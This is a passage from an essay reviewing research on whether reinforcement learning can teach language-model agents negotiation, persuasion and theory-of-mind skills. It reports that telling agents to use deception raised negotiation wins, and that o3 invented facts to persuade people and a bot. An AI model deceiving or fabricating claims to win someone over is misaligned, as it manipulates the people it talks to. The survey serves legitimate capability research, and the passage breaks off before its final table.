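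Defenders of the ready-made view can reasonably attribute much of this to developers training assistants to be forthcoming and agreeable. An assistant that reveals everything and accepts the first offer will look unskilled in a negotiation even if it could do better. O'Neill and colleagues describe a tension between being a "helpful assistant" and a "competitive player". In their game, the pool of models promised military support to opponents about six times as often per deal as humans did.

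If the models do poorly because of their default behavior, a prompt should help, and it did. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to negotiate more aggressively, the win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Telling them to use deception when necessary raised it to 32.7%, which closes roughly half the gap to the human rate, though the comparison is loose because the starting positions differ. Duffy and colleagues found a larger effect in Diplomacy, where more aggressive instructions raised one small model's wins from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. Those instructions were mostly about moving units instead of leaving them in place, so the result is better evidence about timid play than about social skill. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that models and humans use different mixes of tactics in that game, and that fine-tuning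 on human games brings the models closer to the human mix.

Agreeableness may also hurt a player's chances of winning less than it seems to. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 79.8% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for humans, and still won about as often as they did.

Some kinds of prompt can reduce a failure when others do not. In the 2025 persuasion game, Moore and colleagues hinted to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, that it might want to ask the target questions, but this did not improve its success rate. Showing the model a complete winning game raised the rate from about 20% to 60%, and making it choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on every turn raised the rate to 80%. These figures are rough, with only 20 games per variant, but the differences are large.

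The model could evidently use the answers once it had them, but it did not decide to seek them on its own. Whether this is a bad default or a missing skill is debatable, because the worked game and the forced choice did part of the execution for it. For RL, this distinction matters less than the success rate. At 60%, almost every group of 16 attempts would contain a success, and developers could try removing the help once the model had begun to ask questions by itself. That would be harder with the permit, because nobody knows in advance which questions this official will answer.

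## Whether reinforcement learning strengthens old behaviour or builds new skill

If RL only makes existing behaviour more frequent, it can't do much for an agent that never handles a long exchange well, but if it can also build new skills out of old ones, weak first attempts matter less. Researchers have argued about which is true since 2025, mostly using mathematics, code and synthetic puzzles, where a program can check each answer. They use RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model typically receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

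### Success in one attempt and success in 256

The argument depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of whether the model can solve the problem at all.

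RL can raise pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while lowering pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. After RL, it solves six of the problems 70% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises to 42%, but its pass@256 falls to 60%, and the base model does better with 46 or more attempts per problem.

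Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models, on maths, code and problems with images. In one run they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
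| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of RL-trained models stays within the bounds of the base model.

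One objection is that a model could reach the right answer by luck in 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the easily guessed problems and read the working on the hardest ones that remained. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern also held for code, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

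A more serious objection is that a falling total can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that some questions gained a correct solution, but more lost one. Current RL therefore reaches some new solutions but usually loses more than it gains.

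The losses matter for social strategies because they affect problems the model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RL is safest where the correct answer already appears fairly often, and that problems the model solves only with many samples are fragile. A way of winning over an official that works once in a thousand attempts would be similarly fragile.

### Problems the base model never solved

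The best-known evidence for new skill is ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which ran RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. On many tasks the base model failed in every sample and the trained model succeeded in every one. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains why longer training could matter. As with Geodesic's simple learner, RL first reinforces good answers that are already common, and a better but rare answer becomes more likely only later. The run in the table doesn't show this later stage, since pass@256 was still falling after 450 steps, but 450 steps may be too few.

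A model may also be able to solve a problem that it failed in every sample before RL. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all of 1,024 samples about 36% of the time, but a long RL run could sample some successes and strengthen them. Showing that RL built a new skill therefore requires more control over what the model knew beforehand.

Yuan and colleagues got some of that control by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 small functions that transform a string of letters, for example by deleting repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, then hid the definitions. They ran RL on problems that apply two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in RL.

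Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although RL training had never included problems with more than two functions. When RL used only single functions, accuracy was near zero on problems with more than two. The RL-trained model's advantage over the starting model also grew with more samples, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. On five-function problems, it led by 4 percentage points at pass@1 and about 25 at pass@1024.

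The kinds of errors the model made also changed. Before RL, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, for instance by working out only one function. After RL on pairs of functions, those errors disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were mistakes in applying a single function.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this because they used problems that base models could already solve with enough samples, so RL put little pressure on the models to learn anything new. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. RL mostly sharpened a model that had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model.

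Llama's pretraining data is still unknown, so it may have included similar practice on other material. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that doubt by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules replace a symbol with a short string, or the reverse. In pretraining, the model saw only long chains of single replacements. In RL, it had to reduce a string to one symbol and was rewarded only for ending on the right one.

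The harder problems were too long to solve one replacement at a time within the model's limit of 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 samples each. These roughly 33,000 failures make a hidden success rate of one in a thousand implausible. After RL on only the three easier levels, the model could solve such problems within 16 samples.

The model had learned to combine steps. If "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". The combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about round 12,500 they were more common than single steps. The model also reused them across problems, so it wasn't just finding them by chance.

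The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. At four levels where the problems were too long to solve step by step, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems with 16 samples per problem, while the starting model rarely solved any even with 1,024. The RL-trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never shown or required, and used it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

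This is the strongest evidence here that RL can build a strategy. However, the pretrained model failed partly because it lacked room, and RL taught it to do familiar things more compactly. Negotiating would require much more than that.

### Elicitation, creation and the role of failure

Li and Liu propose distinguishing elicitation from creation by a model's "accessible support", the behaviours it can practically produce within a given budget of sampling and training. Elicitation is training that makes these behaviours more reliable, and creation is training that adds new ones. By this test, most of what Yue and colleagues measured is elicitation, while the combined steps in the artificial language look like creation.

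Li and Liu distinguish four cases, and the permit example from earlier sections can illustrate each:

- **Basin.** The model already does it regularly, like writing a courteous email.
- **Tail.** The complete behaviour is rare but turns up with enough samples, like a single email that guesses the official's real worry.
- **Barrier.** Success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, like a twenty-email exchange in which the agent must keep reading the official correctly.
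- **Unsupported.** The model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so there is nothing to strengthen.

RL alone handles the first two cases. For the third, Li and Liu say that RL needs something else to change which attempts the model makes, such as search, rewards for useful steps or interaction with an environment. Easier versions of the task seem to have served that purpose in the string and symbol experiments. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead used a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of what the model could solve, then applied RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose.

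Li and Liu also argue that people too readily credit RL for gains that come from selecting good samples. A fairer comparison would be with a second model trained to imitate successful samples, without RL. Yuan and colleagues ran such a comparison on the two-function problems. Imitation never scored above 2.6% on three-function problems, compared with 27% for RL.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why failures are so useful. Suppose that n of G attempts succeed, and that some feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Group-based RL pushes the feature up or down according to the sign of

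k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Imitation uses only the successes, whereas RL also uses the failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts get the permit, and a flattering opening appears in 3 of those 4 and in 9 of the 12 failures. Both fractions are 75%, so RL neither encourages nor discourages the flattery, while a model that imitates the successes will learn to flatter three times in four. This partly answers the worry that RL picks up useless habits along with useful ones, although in any single group a useless habit may still be more common among the successes by chance.

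### What the pretrained model has to supply

RL can teach a model to combine skills only if the model already has those skills. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on string problems alone raised accuracy on three-number games from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basic skills of Countdown, while a model without those skills failed completely.

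Seeing the individual steps in pretraining was not always enough for a model to learn to combine them. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining data so that two models saw equally many reducing steps, but one saw them in succession less often. That model never reliably learned the combined steps. If social skills work the same way, a million isolated tips on negotiation would prepare a model less well than complete transcripts in which one move leads to the next. Pretraining would then prepare models better for public argument than for bribery, which leaves few transcripts.

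*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pretraining more broadly, using chess. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and applied RL on chess puzzles. Ranking the models by how well they predicted human moves after pretraining gave almost the same order as ranking them by how well they solved puzzles after a given amount of RL (absolute rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99). Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

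On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard ones, it promoted some correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but also strengthened wrong ones. Some of these correct moves may already have been common enough for ordinary sampling to find. RL also led the models to consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

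These results support the idea that RL inherits a great deal. However, the chess models learned from millions of games that people had played, and never from a chess book or the kind of maxims that Ryle's player had memorised. The study therefore does not show whether descriptive knowledge would have helped.

### When the environment answers back

Most of these tasks end with a single response, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL over several turns might do more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with a model that could search a small set of documents. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the model solved 77 of 100 at least once in 64 attempts before RL and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance, though Zhai and colleagues call the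 gain substantial. The model's results in mathematics, which was not part of the RL training, did not change.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage from RL. On four kinds of task, including writing code and querying databases, the RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of samples grew. To find out why, they put a base model and its RL-trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. The RL-trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a simple grid game, so its individual steps were, if anything, slightly worse.

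The difference between the models appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the RL-trained model made the better next move in about two thirds of cases. It went on to complete 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model, and 51.3% of the grid games, compared with 38.6%. Each of its actions was plausible for the base model, but the base model would rarely have put so many good ones together. RL therefore seems to improve recovery from mistakes, the ability that matters most in a long exchange.

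Unfortunately, recovery takes extra turns. The advantage shrank when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, and in some tasks it reversed. The RL-trained model also did no better than the base model in the early part of a task, and sometimes worse. An official who stops replying after one improper offer leaves no turns for recovery, so this kind of training might do little for the agent's first email. (Varying the number of turns during training helped with both problems.)

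### Inherited parts, trained coordination

These experiments suggest a middle view, in which RL teaches a model to combine behaviours it already has into a strategy. A pretrained model can probably already carry out many parts of a social strategy, such as asking a tactful question, conceding a minor point or apologising briefly. RL would train it to choose among them, put them in a sensible order and change course when one fails. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives a simple example of learning to choose. Models that had learned to work both forwards and backwards through a problem learned during RL which method suited each type of problem. Models that knew only one method made essentially no progress on the problems it didn't suit.

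On this view, the choice of RL tasks matters a lot. Rewarding single well-written emails would resemble RL on single functions, which taught the string model almost nothing about combining them. Training on short exchanges that need two coordinated moves might be enough to start with, although the gains in the string task fell by about half with each added function. The middle view also predicts that RL will do little to improve a strategy if the model lacks one of the skills it requires, such as telling irritation from haste in a short reply.

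The analogy is limited because the effect of a social move, unlike that of a string function, depends on what came before it. A concession looks generous after a friendly exchange but weak after a threat. A model that knew every part could still face a harder problem than any of these experiments posed, because the official, unlike the search tool or the grid game, forms an opinion of the agent during the exchange.

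The rewards in these experiments are also unusually exact. A correct method in mathematics nearly always earns its reward, but an official may refuse an excellent application or approve a poor one. Suppose a better approach raises the chance of approval from 20% to 30%, and half of a group of 16 attempts use it. In about 22% of such groups, the better approach will win fewer permits than the worse one, and training will make the model less likely to use it. Over many groups, training should still favour the better approach, but RL needs more attempts to discover a social skill than an equally useful trick in algebra.

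## Whether models act on what they know about other minds

If RL mostly teaches a model to combine skills it already has, those skills must include understanding the other person and acting on that understanding. An agent that works out that the official fears a complaint from the neighbour gains nothing unless it changes its next email. Riemer and colleagues, whose rock-paper-scissors players appeared earlier, call predicting what another agent will do "literal theory of mind" and choosing well in response "functional theory of mind".

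### Predicting a move and answering it

They measure the literal kind by the distance between the other agent's actual moves and the moves the model predicted, which in their experiments is just the percentage of wrong predictions. They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward that the model missed over a series of rounds:

Δ = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and rₜ* is what the best possible player would have earned against the same partner.

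Over 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against partners who never changed their move, the pretrained model Llama-2 70B predicted the next move correctly 96.8% of the time. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so playing the winning move every time earns 1 per round, while random play averages 0. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score, which makes it 1 per round for random play. If the model had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, close to that of random play.

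This is roughly what pretraining should produce, since it rewards prediction and not winning. The chat version of the same model predicted slightly worse (92.1%) and played slightly better (a regret of 0.857), which fits the explanation, although the margins of error for the two regrets overlap.

More surprisingly, giving a model the prediction didn't solve the problem. Mixtral, another open model, received its own forecast in the prompt before choosing. The forecast was right 92% of the time, and acting on it would have meant a regret of 0.119, but Mixtral's regret was 0.643. The newer Llama-3 70B did better, with a regret of 0.238 when the prompt stated the partner's actual next move. A very simple learning program, which was given neither the partner's next move nor the payoffs at the start, had a regret of 0.083.

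Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RL. Against partners with a fixed move, its regret was only 0.074, even though it predicted their moves correctly 63.7% of the time. So a model can also respond well to a partner without reliably predicting its moves. This model's regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.906 against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on the model's own, compared with 0.224 for the simple program. Against such a partner, it did very well in a coordination game and very badly in the prisoner's dilemma. The official is more like the tit-for-tat partner, since what he does next depends on the agent's last email.

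Riemer and colleagues concede that RL would easily fix the failures in these games. A model that plays at random plays Paper a third of the time, so it would beat Rock often enough to learn from its wins. But to learn to base its choices on its predictions, the model would need partners with different habits, since RL against Rock alone could just teach it to play Paper.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

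Story questions test a simpler version of the same ability, in which the model never has to make a move of its own. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, collected 1,147 two-sentence stories in which one person doesn't know something important. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

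- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? No, because she can't see through the can.
- What will she probably do next, pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay, because she doesn't know.
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? Yes, given what she knew.

The first question asks for a mental state, and the other two require the model to use it. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. These are some of the results from the 2026 conference version of the paper, which covers 21 models:

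| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15.3% is far below chance, so something must be biasing GPT-4o towards the wrong answer. The model probably judges Mary as if she had the same information it has. In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep his distance and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote several sentences about how dangerous the snake was and gave the same answer.

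An agent with this fault might correctly say that the official wrongly believes the neighbour has a veto over the permit, but still expect the official to approve the application because the agent knows there is no veto.

Gu and colleagues put the awareness question, with the model's own answer, above the question about what Mary will do. This reminder raised GPT-4o's score on behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judging whether the action was reasonable, Claude's score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's only reached 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference.

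### Missing capacity or latent competence

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) sets out two explanations for such gaps. One is a capacity limitation, meaning that the model lacks some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a behaviour. The other is latent competence, meaning that the model has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't consistently use it. If the explanation is latent competence, a little help should recover much of the missing performance.

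They tested this on three fairly small models with several kinds of help. One was the reminder. Another was an answered behaviour question about a different story of the same type, placed in the prompt. The third, test-time training, used that same answered question to adjust the model itself. It attached a small set of adjustable parameters to the top quarter of the model's layers, took three training steps towards the right answer, asked the new question, and then reset everything before the next story. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

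| Help given | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Told to think step by step | 100.0% | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Answered example in the prompt | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Test-time training | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

Most of the recovery in behaviour comes from the reminder. Its effect is also the best evidence for latent competence, because the reminder contains nothing about Mary that the model hadn't just generated itself. But the reminder also identifies which fact matters, and working that out may be a large part of the skill.

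The gains from answered examples are harder to interpret. Saxena and colleagues point out that the examples may have supplied some of the knowledge the model needed, so recovery doesn't establish that the model already had all of it. A model that has just seen the right answer for one shopper with a defective product has a good hint about the next. The researchers also trained the models on the example stories without the answers, and scores barely changed (Llama's overall score went from 51.5% to 51.7%). The gains from training therefore seem to have come from the answers.

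The design of the stories makes this problem worse. The character is always unaware, so the right answer is always "no" on awareness, the action of someone who doesn't know on behaviour, and "reasonable" on reasonableness. A model could learn to pick the naive action without considering what the character knows. Llama's results look a bit like this. After seeing an answered behaviour question, it did far better on behaviour, but its score on reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught it to reason from Mary's point of view, both scores should have risen. Both did rise for GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The same worry applies to the 99.4% for awareness, because a model that tends to answer "no" would do well on that question too.

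The exact figures also depend on how the model is tested, though the gap between awareness and behaviour appears either way. Gu and colleagues, who had models write an answer, report 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for the same Llama model on the same three questions. Saxena and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option, which may explain why their figures differ.

Persistent failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the capacity either, since better help might exist. But one result from Saxena and colleagues does suggest a real limit in models of this size. In the DynToM test, a character's beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. For example, a hotel analyst suspects some guests, learns that they are on a scavenger hunt, and later discovers that a member of staff is stealing. The models had to say how such beliefs changed from scene to scene, choosing from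 seven or eight options. Even with a table of the character's correct mental state in every scene, Llama scored only 22.0%, up from 19.7% with no help, and GPT-oss-20B remained close to guessing. The models could do little with the right facts even when they had them. An agent on its seventh email has to follow this kind of change without such a table.

The reminder suggests that, for Mary's kind of problem, RL might reinforce models reminding themselves, for example by writing "he thinks the neighbour has a veto" before drafting the email. Telling models to think step by step didn't reliably produce such a sentence, but RL could make it a habit if it led to more permits. The 28.9% is the share of stories that Llama got right, not a success rate per attempt. If Llama fails on the same stories every time, RL has no successes to reward on those.

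### Pressing the wrong button

In the gambling task in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Gemma2 27B often failed to act on its own correct reasoning. The task also shows some of how RL affects such failures. The model chose among buttons and had to follow a rule that adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far. The bonus shrinks as the model presses that button more often, so untried buttons come first.

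The ICLR 2026 version reports a correct-reasoning rate of 87% in its text and 90% in a chart. According to the chart, the model reasoned correctly but made the greedy choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried, in 58% of all steps. It reasoned correctly and pressed the button that the rule recommended in only about 22%. Among steps with correct reasoning, 64% of choices were therefore greedy and 24% were right. When the greedy choice and the right one differ, the right one is a button the model has never pressed. An agent with the same tendency might conclude that it should ask the official what is bothering him, but then send another courteous email because the last one got a friendly reply.

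The researchers then used RL on two smaller versions, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding them for the payoffs they collected. Both ended up with less regret. The 2-billion version tried 12% more of the buttons after 30,000 updates, but after 10,000 it was trying fewer than before training, so short runs could apparently make greed worse. A bonus of 1 point for each untried button raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. RL without written reasoning barely brought the model up to the level of a model that reasoned but had no RL training.

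The models also did much better when forced to try every button first, so they used information fairly well once they had it but did too little to get it. o1-preview showed the same pattern in persuasion games.

RL also helped in a game with an opponent. In noughts and crosses, the 2-billion-parameter model's average result against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average, although it needed a list of legal moves to play well.

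The evidence that RL closes the gap between knowing and doing is indirect, because the detailed figures for the gap come from the 27-billion-parameter model and the training was on the smaller ones. *PaperGuide* (2026) compared a trained and an untrained model directly on a similar task with three buttons. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to read scientific papers made the correct choice in 50.3% of the steps where it reasoned correctly, compared with 41.6% for an untrained model of the same size. The gain is modest, and both models reasoned correctly in fewer than one in five steps.

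### What newer models do

Most of the models so far are small or old. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap has narrowed in simple cases and persists in complicated ones. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) asked models whether a task needed an external tool and then watched whether they used one. It subtracts the share of cases where a model acted rightly on a wrong judgment from the share where it judged rightly and acted wrongly. The difference was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version trained to reason at length. (A difference near zero could also mean that the two kinds of mismatch are equally common.)

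*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) gave agents harder decisions and separately asked them about the facts that determined the right action. For every strong system, including a reasoning model, the biggest source of error was knowing the facts and still acting wrongly. The agents sometimes failed to combine the facts, followed an irrelevant cue, or chose the wrong next sub-goal. Using a tool when one is needed takes a single step from judgment to action, so it makes sense that reasoning helps more with tool use. Choosing what to write to an official is more like the harder decisions in this study.

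Unlike those two studies, several others involve reading an opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) estimated models' beliefs about an opponent from their internal activity and compared these with the moves they made in repeated games. One obstacle to acting on those beliefs was a bias towards the action labelled "A", which the models favoured even when their own beliefs implied that "B" was better. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

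Reasoning seems to strengthen the connection. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model that correctly identified its opponent usually played better, especially when the best reply was to cooperate. The model had more trouble identifying its opponent than acting on a correct identification. It misidentified a tit-for-tat player at the end of almost half of its rounds, but when it identified the player correctly, it learned to reciprocate. It correctly identified a player who moved at random only 26% of the time, yet still chose the best action 87% of the time, because defecting is a safe reply when in doubt. Good play alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its opponent.

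*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) contrasts most clearly with the always-Rock result. People and frontier models played repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. Some bots reacted to the other player, for instance by usually playing whatever would have beaten that player's last move. A program searched for simple models of each player's behavior, and these showed that the frontier LLMs tracked their opponents in a more sophisticated way than people did. Google develops Gemini, one of the model families tested, and also built the search program. Still, tracking an opponent, which seemed to be a basic failure of 2023's models, has apparently become a strength, at least against bots with simple habits.

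Opponents with less regular habits are harder to predict. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini play leaders in simulated nuclear crises and forecast each other's moves on an escalation scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude's average error was 85 points, GPT-5.2's was 97 and Gemini's was 149. Claude also exploited the patterns it found in its opponents, which is functional theory of mind in a fairly demanding setting. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. Each model's average includes forecasts that were catastrophically wrong when it mattered most, which would be a serious weakness in an agent that can lose the permit with a single email.

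## How models persuade people in live conversation

People can be easier to deal with than a hostile leader in a war game or a bot that plays tit-for-tat. They often say what they want before anyone asks, overlook a clumsy message, and change their minds for reasons the other side didn't expect. So persuading them may not require the adaptive execution that the separate-skill view treats as essential, and experiments with thousands of people suggest that it often doesn't, at least when the aim is to change an opinion in a text conversation.

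### A game that punishes full disclosure

In MindGames, Moore and colleagues' persuasion game from earlier sections, the target chooses among three proposals, such as policies on language models. Each proposal may affect three things, here safety, development speed and public trust, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, including four that the target doesn't know.

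In one example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. A proposal gains a point for each effect the target likes and loses a point for each it dislikes. (The starting scores here are illustrative.)

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also, C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
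| Also, B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row, A and C tie, and the target stays with the proposal it already preferred. The persuader therefore has to disclose the fact about A and the fact about C, and reveal nothing about B. The same disclosures would backfire with a target that disliked fast development.

In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the "hidden" version it has to ask. Moore and colleagues tried both versions with three kinds of target. The first was a rational bot, which accepts every fact it is given and ignores rhetoric. The second was people role-playing assigned values, with a bonus for choosing well. The third was people with their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025 that is well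 behind current ones.

| Target | Version | o3 succeeds | Humans succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot with hidden values, o3 did no better than random disclosure. Human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and made 2.5 disclosures per game, while o3 asked 4.7 and made 5.3. In one game, o3 failed to persuade the bot after opening with praise for A for speeding up development and raising trust, then repeating the pitch twice. It asked about the bot's values only in its fourth message, and learned that the bot disliked both effects. It argued for faster development anyway, and later claimed that A's effect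 on safety was several times larger than the other effects, a detail that isn't in the game.

o3's 65% in the revealed version shows that it could work out which facts to disclose once it knew the target's mind. What it failed to do was find out.

The 2025 experiments with other models help to separate those two abilities. With the forced choice between asking and disclosing described earlier, o1-preview did about as well in the hidden version (80%) as when the target's mind was revealed (78%). GPT-4o and two Llama models, which do not reason at length before replying, also asked more questions when Moore and colleagues gave them this kind of help, in some cases in every game. But they won no more often, and even in the revealed version they won 20% of games or fewer. So similar failures in the hidden version had different causes. o1-preview had an ability that it didn't use, whereas the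 other models lacked one. This difference appeared only when the researchers tried to elicit the ability.

Longer conversations didn't help the models either. They won about as often with one message as with eight, so they apparently learned nothing useful from the bot's replies. Human persuaders had won none of their games after one message, but 20% after three and 29% after eight.

### The same approach works on people

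When people played a role, o3's success rate in the hidden version rose from 6% to 51%. It went from trailing human persuaders to leading them, though the lead could be due to chance. It asked even fewer questions than before, at 0.4 per game.

Moore and colleagues then checked what the rational bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. Only 2% of o3's conversations in the hidden version would have persuaded the bot, the same share as for human persuaders, so something other than well-chosen disclosures was persuading people.

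Across all the role-playing games, people chose at least as well as the bot would have. Their choices were equally good for them in 81% of cases and better in the other 19%. Some of the gap between 6% and 51% comes from how the bot handles ties. When two options are equally good, the bot keeps its old preference, whereas a person may go along with the persuader. This makes the bot unusually hard to persuade.

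People also volunteered information. In one conversation from the third experiment, the target asked the questions, and each one showed o3 what to talk about next. When the target asked how an ocean energy proposal would strengthen marine life, o3 described floating turbines with shields to protect fish, and a fund for restoring kelp and coral. It made up these details, since the game says only that the proposal helps marine ecosystems. The target then asked about harm and about the alternatives, received a confident answer each time, and chose o3's proposal.

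The third experiment is the most realistic but also the weakest. The 94% comes from only 18 games, because Moore and colleagues discarded the 224 games, out of 422, in which the person's first choice didn't match the survey. When they kept those games, o3 still did significantly better than human persuaders, and it also did so in the hidden version.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without the kind of theory of mind the bot requires. They acknowledge that its failure against the bot could also come from weak planning or poor tracking of what it has learned. They suggest that o3 succeeds with people partly by flooding them with information, but their data give this little support. In the role-playing games, the number of distinct facts made no clear difference, and longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for who was persuading.

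### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Much larger experiments support the idea that information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The table gives the change in opinion compared with a chat about something non-political:

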